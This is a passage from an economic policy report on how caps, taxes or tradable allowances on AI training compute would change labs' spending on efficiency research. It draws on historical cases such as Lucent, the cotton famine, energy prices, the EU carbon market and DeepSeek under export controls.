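Lucent's revenue fell by 60% in two years, its research spending by 57% and its staff by 55%, or 42,500 people. Research spending fell almost as fast as revenue, with an elasticity of about 0.9. Some of the 42,500 people kept their jobs because Lucent sold factories and whole businesses to other companies. Research spending stayed between 16% and 19% of revenue, so managers cut it about as hard as everything else.

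Bell Labs survived, but its research far from any product did badly. In 2008 its parent company, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics, where Bell Labs had won several Nobel Prizes. AI efficiency research is much closer to the product. A method that cuts training costs by a third can pay for itself in the next model, so a shrinking lab would probably protect efficiency research better than long-range work.

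Lucent's fall is a harsh comparison for a capped AI firm, because Lucent lost actual sales, while a cap would mostly lower expected sales and leave existing models on the market. Lucent was also short of cash, and Anthropic has plenty after its share sale. OpenAI is more like Lucent because it still depends on investors for cash.

### Who could replace private money

Drug research has a large public funder. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health spent $28.5 billion on research, while the main American drug companies reported about $40 billion, according to figures that Dubois and colleagues cite. AI research has no comparable public funder. Anthropic alone spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, while the US National Science Foundation has around $9 billion a year for all the fields of science it supports. A government would have to multiply its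 ordinary science funding many times to replace even half of what the leading labs spend.

Governments that had just agreed to slow AI down would have little reason to fund efficiency research, which would weaken their own treaty. Some might fund it anyway, for military purposes or in case the treaty collapsed. Countries outside the treaty would be less reluctant, but most have less money and fewer specialists.

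A training run at the strictest proposed cap is cheap, so universities need less money to take part, and the scarcer resource for them may be people. In a CSET survey of more than four hundred AI researchers, more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a limit on their choice of projects, and as a priority if they had more money. Most said grants would be useful, and many also wanted compute. Academics reported spending less on compute than industry researchers but using similar amounts of hardware. Most academics didn't consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

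If that is right, a fall in private pay would help universities. Goolsbee argued that government spending crowds out private research by raising the wages firms pay. Today's labs presumably crowd out university research in the same way. If AI researchers' pay fell by 30%, a grant that now supports ten people would support fourteen. Universities would then continue some of the work that the labs dropped, and because academics publish their methods, other developers could use the results sooner.

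However, CSET published the survey in 2023, before the large increase in AI spending, and it covered the whole field. The respondents who used the most compute, and so most resemble frontier lab staff, worried more about getting enough of it.

*Market Size and Research*, an economics working paper, gives some further reason to think that academic work would continue. It found no effect of Medicare Part D on upstream biomedical research, the science that later drug development draws on, in the ten years after the programme started. Scientists didn't respond to the larger market, so they might not leave if a market shrinks. But public funders pay for much of that science, while AI firms do much of their field's basic research themselves.

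Open-source developers would be a weaker replacement. The strongest open-weight models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Amazon, which pay for them out of profits or investors' money, and a cap would affect both. Volunteers can improve training code and data, and under a low cap they could test their ideas at close to the legal limit. Their contribution would grow, but it could hardly make up for losing a large lab's research staff.

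### A range for AI firms

If investors expect a cap to last, a reasonable range for the elasticity of research budgets with respect to expected revenue is 0.25 to 1, with 0.5 as a middle guess. That guess is close to the Congressional Budget Office's 0.45 for drugs and to one of the few estimates that use research spending itself. Giaccotto and colleagues (2005) found that a 1% rise in drug prices was associated with 0.58% more research spending, although Filson and colleagues distrust their method, which follows a whole industry over time without a comparison group.

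The table shows what the range implies if expected revenue halves. It assumes that firms cut staff and computing in the same proportion. The headcount column uses labour-supply elasticities from 0.5 to 2.

| Elasticity of the research budget | Fall in the research budget | Fall in research headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 6–11% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 11–21% |
| 1 | 50% | 21–37% |

Two differences between AI and drugs point toward the top of the range. AI research pays off within a year or so instead of a decade, so firms have less reason to keep funding it through a bad period. Many AI firms also depend on outside investors, who can withdraw their money faster than a drug company's sales can fall. Competition on efficiency points the other way, since no lab can safely cut research alone. Lucent's collapse is a fair guide to a lab that runs short of cash, for which even an elasticity of 1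 may be too low. The American price law is a better guide to a high cap that affects only a small part of expected revenue, in which case the fall in research could be too small to notice.

The earlier worked example used 0.1 for a firm whose budget barely responds to its prospects. That value is below every long-run estimate for drugs, but it would fit a cap that investors expected to end soon. The example's other value, 0.8, is high for a firm with Anthropic's cash but quite possible for one that has to raise money every year.

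## Whether scarcity has steered research toward the scarce input

On the range just given, a lab whose expected revenue halved would have to raise efficiency research's share of its budget by about a fifth in the mildest case, or double it in the most severe, to keep spending on that research steady. Other industries have faced sudden shortages or high prices of inputs they depended on, and economists have used patents to measure how much those industries redirected their research. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, though Chinese labs have worked under American limits on chip exports since 2022.

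### When American cotton stopped arriving

In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the southern United States and 17% from India. After the American Civil War broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. Output in the cotton industry, Britain's largest manufacturing industry, fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirty and had short fibres and seeds that were hard to remove. Machines that worked well on American cotton often damaged it.

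Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three types dealt with the faults of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds, and two kinds of machine that open and clean the fibres. Their share of the patents was 4–6% before the American Civil War, passed 15% during it, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Measured against the other 19 types, patents for these three roughly tripled. Patents that their owners later paid to renew, a sign of an invention's value, rose by at least as much, though that estimate is less certain.

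Total research rose too. Patents for preparing and spinning increased as a whole, while patents for weaving and for other technologies did not. The industry's output was collapsing at the time, but the mills were losing the sales, and their suppliers did much of the inventing. The shortage gave these machine makers a new market. Dobson & Barlow, a firm with 1,600 workers, had sold no gins before the war. It went through four gin designs in four years, and took 53 orders to alter carding machines (which comb and clean the fibre) that mills already owned. An AI firm under a cap, by contrast, would have to invent most of its training methods itself and pay for the work out of its own budget.

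This research went mostly into using Indian cotton, the plentiful substitute, and very little of it went into saving American cotton, the scarce input. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–68, while the waste rate for other cotton stayed at about 10%. This contradicts a literal reading of Hicks's prediction but is consistent with Acemoglu's theory. Acemoglu predicts this pattern when σ is above 1, meaning that users can replace the scarce input fairly easily. An earlier estimate put σ for the two cottons at 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates are higher, though imprecise.

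The result still points to a problem for a cap. The AI counterparts of Indian cotton are the inputs that a treaty leaves alone, such as better data or extra computing when a model answers a question. Research that makes those inputs more useful also raises the capability a firm can get from a legal training run. A regulator would have to lower the cap in response, whichever input the research had improved.

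The expectation that the cotton shortage would last probably gave inventors more reason to design new gins. Many people in the trade doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery, and by August 1862 *The Economist* thought that Southern output might stay smaller and costlier "perhaps for ever". Hanlon also allows for a simpler explanation, that engineers who start making gins find ways to improve them just by making them. An AI lab that does thousands of small training runs because it can't do a large one could learn in a similar way.

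### Dearer energy

Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 onward, a period that includes both oil crises. He followed 22 technologies, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for saving it, such as reusing heat from factories. He estimated how each technology's share of all American patents changed with energy prices, after allowing for government research spending and for how useful earlier patents in the field were to later inventors. Higher prices raised the share, and so did a better stock of existing knowledge. The final version, published in 2002, put the long-run elasticity at about 0.35, so a doubling of energy prices would raise the share by about 28%. Because the study measured shares, it shows that research shifted toward energy but can't show whether total research increased.

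In most of these fields patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp suspected that inventors had used up the easier ideas, and his citation data supported this. In *Lessons From Patents*, Popp (2003) concluded for climate policy that a price rise should increase energy research at once, but that the increase may not last. A burst of efficiency research after an AI cap might fade in the same way. However, a falling cap gets tighter every year, unlike a single jump in price.

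*The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, comes closest to measuring the total. They used Sears catalogues to collect the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993. They separated three kinds of change. Overall progress meant that makers could build a model that was both cheaper and more energy-efficient. A change of direction meant that saving energy became cheaper relative to other improvements. Substitution meant only that makers offered a different selection of models they already knew how to build.

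Energy prices did not affect overall progress, but they changed its direction for some products and changed which models were offered for sale. Much of the efficiency gain came regardless of prices or regulation. If the same held for AI, a cap would redirect research without adding any. The results also suggest that a capped lab's early gains would come from methods it already knew but hadn't used, which takes little new research.

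Newell and colleagues also found that manufacturers responded much more to energy prices once the law required labels that showed buyers how much energy a product used. AI customers don't see training efficiency, but under a cap each gain in it would produce a better model, which they do notice.

Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green innovations, which almost exactly matches Popp's elasticity. The ratio of green to other innovations rose by 4.8%. If both figures are right, other innovations must have fallen by about 1.3%, since 1.034 divided by 1.048 is 0.987. Total innovation would then have grown only if green innovations already made up more than about 28% of the total, and in most industries their share is much smaller. Both figures have margins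 of error, so the true change in other innovations could easily be zero. Still, the results are not evidence that higher energy prices increased research overall.

Economists who model climate policy have made opposite assumptions about whether energy research displaces other research. According to VoxEU's *Where does energy R&D come from?*, William Nordhaus assumed a fixed supply of researchers, so every extra hour on energy was taken from another subject. Another model treated energy research and other research as complements, and predicted a larger benefit from policy. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, tested for displacement by linking firms' patents to their accounts. At alternative-energy companies, more patents in that field went with fewer in others, but they found no such trade-off at car makers. An AI lab is probably more like the alternative-energy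 companies, because so many of its projects need the same few hundred people.

### A legal cap on carbon

A price rise and a naval blockade only loosely resemble a treaty. The European Union's carbon market is a closer comparison because it is a legal limit. Since 2005 it has capped the total emissions of power stations and heavy industry, handed out or sold allowances within that cap, and let firms trade them.

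The EU carbon market covers only plants above certain sizes, so two similar companies can end up on opposite sides of the line. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, compared the patents of regulated firms with those of similar unregulated firms. The market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10%. Their other patenting did not fall relative to the comparison firms, which suggests that the extra low-carbon work did not displace other research. Firms outside the market did not change their patenting. Because regulated firms hold only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents, the market raised the European total by just under 1%.

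This is the best evidence that a legal cap can add efficiency research without taking it from elsewhere. But the carbon market put very little pressure on the firms' budgets. Governments gave out so many allowances at the start that their price fell almost to zero in 2007, and a firm that ran short could always buy more. People also kept using electricity and steel. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review of environmental rules in general, which found that their effects on firms' competitiveness were mostly small. So these firms had a new reason to do low-carbon research and nearly as much money as before, whereas a capped AI firm would have a similar reason but might have less money.

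A 10% response is also small. If efficiency research takes a fifth of a lab's budget, a 10% rise brings its share to 22%, which would offset only a 9% cut in the total budget.

### Chinese laboratories under American export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. Nvidia responded to the first round with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, and sold it in China until the October 2023 rules barred it.

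DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta that did no better on benchmarks. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama took 30.8 million, 11 times as many, on better chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* treats DeepSeek as a case study in what strong incentives can do for efficiency, as do many commentators.

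DeepSeek described the techniques behind V3 in the technical report it published with the model. Those techniques are the best place to check whether scarcity caused the invention.

| Technique | What it does | Limit it relieves | Does it cut the number of operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping communication with calculation, with part of each chip reserved for data traffic | Chips keep working while data moves between them | The H800's slow connections | No |
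| Mixed-precision training | Stores many numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 | Chip time and memory | No, but each operation takes less time |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the model's record of earlier text | Memory, mainly when the model is running | Slightly |
| Mixture of experts | Uses a small part of the model for each word | Total computing, on any chip | Yes |

The first row shows the clearest response to a hardware limit. The controls had made communication between chips scarce, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote very low-level code to use less of it. This is a good example of induced innovation, but it saved communication rather than FLOP, so it wouldn't help a firm facing a legal limit on FLOP. The one technique that greatly reduces the number of operations is the mixture of experts. Researchers had the basic idea in 1991, and Google scaled it up in language models years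 before the controls. It also increases traffic between chips, which made the H800's limited communication a bigger problem.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, note that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained on chips that complied with the export controls, and that their developers used common modelling and training techniques. If so, the shortage mostly made Chinese labs apply known methods more thoroughly, as the appliance makers did when they changed which products they offered. DeepSeek researchers went further in 2025, when they published a form of sparse attention, in which a model looks back at only part of the earlier text. Sanderson and colleagues report that it sped up the two halves of a training step ninefold and sixfold. OpenAI had published an early version in 2019 without a chip shortage to prompt it.

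The ratio of 11 also exaggerates what DeepSeek achieved. Llama 3.1-405B was inefficient even by American standards, which is why a critic wanted to drop it from Scher's estimates. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what the usual fall in costs would have produced by then. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, but the dates support his argument. American labs were also getting much more from their chips in those years, and nobody has shown that Chinese labs improved faster.

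"Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote. He said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had also founded, was funding the company. DeepSeek is therefore some evidence about how labs redirect research when compute is short but money isn't, though not about what a lab does when investors leave at the same time.

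Four other things besides scarcity may explain its success.

- **Stockpiles.** High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls, so the shortage was milder than the rules suggest.
- **Foreign models.** OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. A lab that follows others can save compute in this way for as long as somebody else pays for the larger runs, which a global cap would forbid.
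- **State support.** China's government set up a third national chip fund in 2024, of about $47 billion, and it regards AI as a strategic industry.
- **A growing market.** Chinese labs were chasing customers whom American companies had already shown to exist, in a world market that was growing several times over each year.

The export controls made chips scarce for experiments as well as final runs, whereas a cap on single runs would leave chips available for experiments. Researchers at a capped American lab could therefore test many more ideas than researchers at DeepSeek could, and might well make faster progress.

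The newest evidence doesn't settle much. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in the thirteen months to early 2025. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which combines benchmark results into a single index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and ranked it above the other leading Chinese open-weight models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The two comparisons use different scales, so they show that the gap hasn't closed but not whether it has widened.

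Chips were also still scarce. Gupta and Reddie record that the US government authorised sales of the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, but Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). After four years of scarcity, Chinese labs are close behind the leaders but not ahead. Redirected research may have made up for part of the missing compute, or the labs may simply have followed the leaders; either could explain this result.

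### A model of a cap with tradable allowances

*AI Cap-and-Trade* is the only paper that models an AI cap together with a market in allowances. Its authors thought that capping all the computing used in AI development would be too harsh on research, so their scheme limits only the electricity that firms use to run models for customers and leaves training uncapped.

In the model a firm chooses how many FLOP, x, to use in a year, and tries to make this as large as possible:

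−x^(−k) − ax

A firm that trains a model with x FLOP minimizes x^(-k) + ax. The first term is the model's error, which falls as x rises, and k sets how quickly. The second is the compute bill at a price of a per FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). When firms can also trade allowances at a price of b per FLOP, each FLOP effectively costs a + b, and the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), so firms would use fewer FLOP.

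With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the firm's compute falls from 1 unit of FLOP to half a unit. Its error doubles because k is fixed and the model includes no research that could make up for the lost compute.

Let e be algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1, so that the error becomes (ex)^(−k). In the example, the scarcity created by the scheme doubles the firm's reward for a 1% gain in e, from 0.01 to 0.02, as Hicks would have expected. But this result depends on the form of the first term. Because the error can't fall below zero, the firm is in the concave case described earlier. The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI fit the convex case better, and in that case scarcity lowers the reward.

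Another difficulty is that the scheme would reward hardware efficiency permanently but algorithmic efficiency for only about two years. A firm receives allowances in proportion to a rolling average of its recent FLOP use, multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per FLOP. Better chips and cooling bring the firm below the benchmark and leave it with allowances to sell every year. But suppose a firm uses 100 units of FLOP and gets 100 allowances, and a better algorithm then cuts its use to 50. It can sell 50 allowances at first. Once the rolling average catches up, it receives only 50 and has none to sell, though it still saves on electricity.

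The paper also mentions that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold without any such scheme. The paper describes the existing incentive, lower energy bills, as indirect and insufficient. The thirtyfold cut counts against calling it insufficient, and a company whose use is growing quickly has an obvious reason to improve efficiency.

### Whether customers kept buying

The Sears catalogues offer a small test of how much demand matters. Newell and colleagues recorded energy prices and the number of units sold nationally each year.

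| Product | Yearly growth in units sold | Yearly change in energy price | Yearly gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central air conditioners, 1967–1988 | 7.2% | +0.3% | 2.5% |
| Room air conditioners, 1958–1993 | 1.8% | −0.3% | 1.2% |
| Gas water heaters, 1962–1993 | 1.1% | +0.9% | 0.3% |

If energy prices had been the main influence, water heaters should have improved fastest, but they improved slowest. The products whose sales grew the most also gained the most efficiency. Three products are too few to prove anything, prices varied a lot within these periods, and water heaters may have had less room to improve. But the pattern fits the drug studies, in which research followed market size.

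In each of these cases, some firms had a growing market. The cotton machine makers sold to mills that had to replace their equipment. Makers of energy-saving products had more to offer customers when energy became expensive. Europe's power companies and steelworks kept their buyers, and DeepSeek was selling into a rapidly growing market. A global cap also involves scarcity, and in one respect it is stricter than any of these cases, because no firm can pay to exceed it. But under a cap, demand may not grow as investors expect it to when models improve.

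The table combines the measured responses with the budget cuts in the previous section. It starts from a lab's present spending on efficiency research, raises that research's share of the budget by as much as it rose in each case, and then cuts the total budget.

| Case | Rise in research on the problem | Efficiency spending if the budget falls 16% | If it falls 29% | If it falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
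| European carbon market | 10% | 8% lower | 22% lower | 45% lower |
| Energy prices double | 28% | 7% higher | 10% lower | 36% lower |
| American Civil War | about threefold | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

Patents are an imperfect measure of research spending and, like counts of new drugs, probably understate how much it shifts. A tight cap could also raise the shadow price of compute far more than twofold, and no study of energy prices covers a change of that size. Both points support the case for redirection and make the first row too pessimistic for a tight cap.

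The cotton result is harder to apply to AI, partly because other firms paid for the inventions. Another reason is that a mill without American cotton had to process Indian cotton or close, whereas an AI firm that can't train a larger model can keep selling the one it has.

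## How the design of the cap changes the reward for efficiency research

A firm that can't train a larger model will pay for better algorithms only if it can keep the returns, and that depends on the rules of the cap. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model. The table shows what the firm would gain from it under four cap designs.

| Design | What the firm gains from the method | Where research would probably turn |
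|---|---|---|
| Cap on single runs | Twice the effective compute in its largest legal run | Training methods, post-training, better data |
| Cap on all research compute | The same, plus room for experiments it couldn't otherwise run | Cheaper experiments as well |
| Tax or tradable allowances | A lower bill, allowances to sell, or a larger run | Whatever uses the most taxed compute |
| Cap joined to a ban on capability research | Almost nothing it can legally use | Narrow applications |

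### Caps on runs and caps on research

Under a cap on single runs, the firm keeps the whole gain from an efficiency improvement, but the way regulators count compute affects which methods are worth having. MIRI's draft would count operations at 16-bit precision or at the precision the firm uses, whichever gives the higher total. Training with 8-bit numbers would then save chip time without letting the firm do more training under the cap, so the mixed-precision training that helped DeepSeek would be worth less to a capped firm.

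The draft's lower limit on post-training also covers any further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train as of mid-2025. If governments adopted these limits without the draft's ban on research, a method that doubled the efficiency of post-training could improve a model that nobody may legally train from scratch again. That might be worth more than doubling the efficiency of a new run at the cap. Firms could also use their old models to write training data, since the draft defines a training run as only computation that adjusts a model's parameters.

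Calero proposes closing that last gap with a yearly limit on all the compute each company uses for research, including failed runs and generating synthetic data. He would keep a cap on single runs as a backstop, partly because a company could otherwise put its whole allowance into one run.

A research cap makes cheaper experiments much more valuable. Suppose a firm may use 100 units of compute a year and spends 10 on its final run and 90 on experiments, the split estimated for OpenAI in 2024. A technique that gets the same information from experiments with a tenth less compute frees 9 units, almost enough for a second final run. With only a cap on single runs, the firm could have bought those 9 units at the market price. The research cap therefore rewards work such as predicting from small tests which ideas will succeed in large ones. (It also leaves researchers with less compute to do that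 work.)

A firm may have easier ways to get more research compute than improving its algorithms. Calero worries that companies would split into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, or label research as inference. A lab that can double its allowance by registering a second company has little need for an algorithm that doubles its efficiency. He suggests that regulators could check a firm's figures by subtracting its inference compute from the total compute it owns, though a dishonest firm could falsify the inference figure too.

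He would also let companies earn a larger allowance by getting regulators to approve a safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress. If approval raised the allowance by 20%, it would add about as much effective research compute as a 20% gain in efficiency. Labs would presumably move some researchers to safety work, including some who would otherwise have worked on efficiency. This is one of the few ways a cap could redirect research without speeding up the efficiency gains that weaken the cap.

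Calero points out that an equal cap on every company binds only the largest ones. A follower below the cap can still buy more compute, so its reasons for doing efficiency research hardly change. It can also copy the leaders' published methods. He therefore thinks that limits on each company might have to be combined with a limit on the whole field.

### Taxes and tradable allowances

Calero's tax would apply only above a certain amount of research compute, so small companies would pay nothing, and the rate would rise as a company approached the cap. If the rate on a firm's last units of compute is 200%, a method that saves $10 million of compute at market prices saves the firm $30 million. This is close to the case Hicks had in mind, because the scarce input actually costs more.

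Under a tax, the firm can also respond by using more compute, which a cap would forbid. Calero expects companies to become willing to pay more tax as algorithms improve. He sees this as partly an advantage, since less unused capability builds up, but he accepts that the tax would restrain companies less over time. If value is convex, as the revenue figures suggest, firms would use much of what they save to expand.

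A tax also takes money directly from the research budget. If a firm buys $10 billion of research compute and pays 50% tax on the second half, it owes $2.5 billion. Under a cap, it would owe nothing, although it might lose more in expected revenue. Calero notes that a tax makes the industry's payments more predictable for governments, while a cap makes its compute use more predictable. A government that wanted to cut research budgets by a predictable amount would therefore have some reason to prefer the tax.

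Tradable allowances would let a firm profit from efficiency even if it had no use for a more capable model, because it could sell its spare allowances. How long it could do so depends on how regulators allocate allowances, as in the scheme described above that bases them on past use. Calero thinks trading suits AI badly because a FLOP in frontier research isn't equivalent to a FLOP at a start-up, whereas a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it. Allowances would tend to go to the firms that could pay the most, which may be the ones regulators worry about most.

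### A cap that falls as efficiency improves

This report has so far assumed that the cap stays fixed as efficiency rises. If regulators lower it to offset efficiency gains, a firm's own discovery can reduce the compute it is allowed to use. How much of the gain the firm loses depends on whose efficiency the regulator measures.

Suppose there are N equal firms, each with efficiency 1 at the start, and the cap falls in proportion to their average efficiency. Gains in efficiency multiply, so the natural average is the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product:

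cap = C / (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_N)^(1/N)

Here C is the original cap and e₁ is the efficiency of firm 1. If only firm 1 improves, its effective compute is

C × e₁^(1 − 1/N)

If the cap falls in proportion to the rise in firms' geometric average efficiency, a firm that improves its own efficiency keeps a share 1 − 1/N of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, where N is the number of firms. With five firms, that share is 80%. If one of the five triples its efficiency, the average rises by a factor of 3^(1/5), or about 1.25, and the cap falls by about a fifth. The firm ends up with 2.4 times its original effective compute instead of 3 times. Each rival loses about a fifth of its effective compute in any new run, even though its own efficiency hasn't changed.

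A regulator concerned with the most dangerous model would probably base the cap on the efficiency of the leading developer, not the average one. Barnett writes that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. The most efficient firm would reach that point first. If the cap falls in proportion as the leader's efficiency rises, then when the leader triples its efficiency, the cap drops to a third and the leader has the same effective compute as before. A follower's gains don't change the cap, so the follower keeps all of them until it catches up.

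The table shows what happens when one of five equal firms triples its efficiency. Effective compute starts at 1 for everyone.

| What the cap follows | Effective compute of the firm that improved | Effective compute of each rival in a new run | Share of its gain the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed cap) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Average of all five firms | 2.4 | 0.80 | 80% |
| The leader | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0% |
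| Each firm's own efficiency, with a separate cap for each | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Average of the other four firms, with a separate cap for each | 3.0 | 0.76 | 100% |

Economists call the problem in the fourth row the ratchet effect. In centrally planned economies, a factory that beat its production target tended to get a higher target the next year, so its manager had a reason not to do too well. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs higher rewards now against higher targets later. An AI firm would face the same choice. Suppose a method is worth $100 million a year for two years, and the regulator adjusts the cap after the first. If the cap follows the leader, a leading firm keeps $100 million of the $200 million. If it follows the average of five firms, the firm keeps about $180 million.

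The last row is a version of the scheme Shleifer proposed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). A regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator then cuts its price to match. Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms, so that a firm keeps what it saves. In his model, every firm then cuts costs by the amount that is best for society. He compared the scheme to Medicare's payments to hospitals, which depend on the patient's diagnosis.

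Shleifer wanted firms to become more efficient, whereas regulators who set a compute cap want the opposite. They should therefore choose a rule that, unlike his, takes away as much of each firm's gain as possible. A cap that adjusts to the average efficiency of many firms comes close to his rule. With twenty equal firms, each would keep 95% of its gain, so the cap would do almost nothing to discourage efficiency research.

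### How much research a falling cap would leave

When firms respond to a falling cap by improving their efficiency, they lower the cap further for each other. If all five firms triple their efficiency, the average triples and the cap falls to a third, so each firm has the same effective compute as before. None of them keeps any of the gain, although each did the research because it expected to keep 80% of it.

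The one-firm model used above shows what this does to spending. With five firms and a cap that follows their average, each does research until 80% of the value of another gain equals its cost:

0.8 × V'(a + t) = r'(a)

All five make the same choice, so effective compute, a + t, stays at its starting level. The figures below use the same invented values and research costs as before.

| Value of effective compute | Research spending per firm, fixed cap | Research spending per firm, cap follows the average |
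|---|---|---|
| Concave (each gain worth less than the last) | $6.75 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Straight line | $3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Convex (each gain worth more than the last) | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

In the concave case, a falling cap increases research. Effective compute never grows, so the firms never reach the point where further gains are worth less, and this outweighs losing a fifth of each gain. In the convex case, which fits the revenue data better, the falling cap cuts research spending by more than half.

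When the cap follows the leader, more than one level of research can be stable. If no firm does any research, the first one to try would become the leader and gain nothing, so all five might do none. If all five reach a tenfold gain, a firm that did less would fall behind, so that outcome is stable too. In the straight-line case, any common gain from none to tenfold is stable. The firms would all prefer to do none, since their effective compute is the same either way and research costs money. Firms that know each other well might settle on doing none without an agreement.

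Rivalry makes that less likely. When the leader triples its efficiency, the effective compute of its rivals' next models falls to a third, so the leader is still three times ahead in new runs. But rivals could presumably keep selling the models they lawfully trained before the cut. Those models have an effective compute of 1, the same as the leader's new model, so the leader wins no customers from its rivals.

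The outcome changes if the leader can train a model before the regulator reacts. The leader then has a model with three times the original effective compute, and the regulator cuts the cap to a third. A rival would need nine times the original efficiency to match that model, which takes two years if efficiency triples annually. The cap then protects the leader from competition, which increases the reward for efficiency research that the rule was meant to remove. Regulators could prevent this by examining a method before allowing the run. MIRI's draft would require developers to hand over the training code in advance for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

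### Hiding gains, and gains on inference

A firm can avoid the ratchet by concealing its efficiency gains. Under a cap that follows the average of five firms, hiding a gain lets the firm keep 100% of it instead of 80%. A leader whose efficiency sets the cap has a much stronger incentive to hide its gains, since it would otherwise keep none of them.

If a firm uses a secret method to train a better model, customers and regulators can see that something has improved. The firm could instead train the same model with less compute, but at the strictest proposed cap that saves well under a million dollars. Hiding the method is therefore worthwhile mainly when the firm expects the cap to rise or end, or when it can attribute the improvement to something else. The second is quite plausible, because estimates of yearly efficiency growth run from 3 to 60 times, and a regulator who can't tell which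 is right would have trouble noticing one firm's secret.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment on a related problem, in which workers hold back because they expect employers to raise output requirements or cut pay. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. AI labs compete too, which is some reason to expect less hiding than the arithmetic implies. But the competition in the experiment was in the labour market, whereas AI labs would compete for customers and couldn't move to a more lenient regulator, because a single international one would set the cap for all of them.

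Savings on inference don't have this problem, because most caps don't cover running a model for customers. A method that cut Anthropic's cost of serving customers by 10% would have saved it $240 million in the first half of 2026, and the company could have sold the freed capacity for up to $1.6 billion at its average revenue per dollar of serving cost. A falling cap wouldn't reduce these gains. Under Calero's research cap, more efficient inference would also let a lab do more research, because its own use of AI coding systems would count toward its limit.

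Unlike the other proposals, the notes to MIRI's draft list advances in inference algorithms among the research that a ban would have to cover, because some of them make models more capable. Under the others, firms that find training research less rewarding would have a good reason to turn to inference. Regulators couldn't treat the two as separate, because some methods, such as mixture of experts, save computation in both. An inference team's discovery could therefore force the regulator to lower the training cap.

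### Announcing the cuts in advance

A government could instead publish a schedule, for example one that cuts the cap by two-thirds every year regardless of progress in algorithms. No firm's discovery would then affect the cap, so each firm would keep its whole gain, as it would under a fixed cap. Firms would also know that they had to triple their efficiency each year to stay level. Of all falling caps, this kind would give firms the strongest incentive to redirect spending to efficiency research, and investors could at least calculate the efficiency gains required.

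The schedule could also be wrong. If the cap falls threefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the largest legal run has 37 times its original effective compute after three years. If efficiency only doubles each year, effective compute falls to 30% of its original level, and firms may lobby hard for relief. A cap that reacts to measured progress avoids these errors if the measurements are good, but it discourages efficiency research and gives firms a reason to distort the measurements.

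Firms also have to believe that the regulator will keep to the schedule. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied relationships in which one side can't commit in advance and can later use information the other side has revealed. If a government announces a schedule but tightens it whenever a lab does unusually well, labs will soon expect this and behave as if the cap reacted to their progress.

MIRI's draft sets no schedule for changing its thresholds and leaves much to discretion. Its technical body would test new models and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. The head of that body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A firm might therefore expect quick cuts that don't always last.

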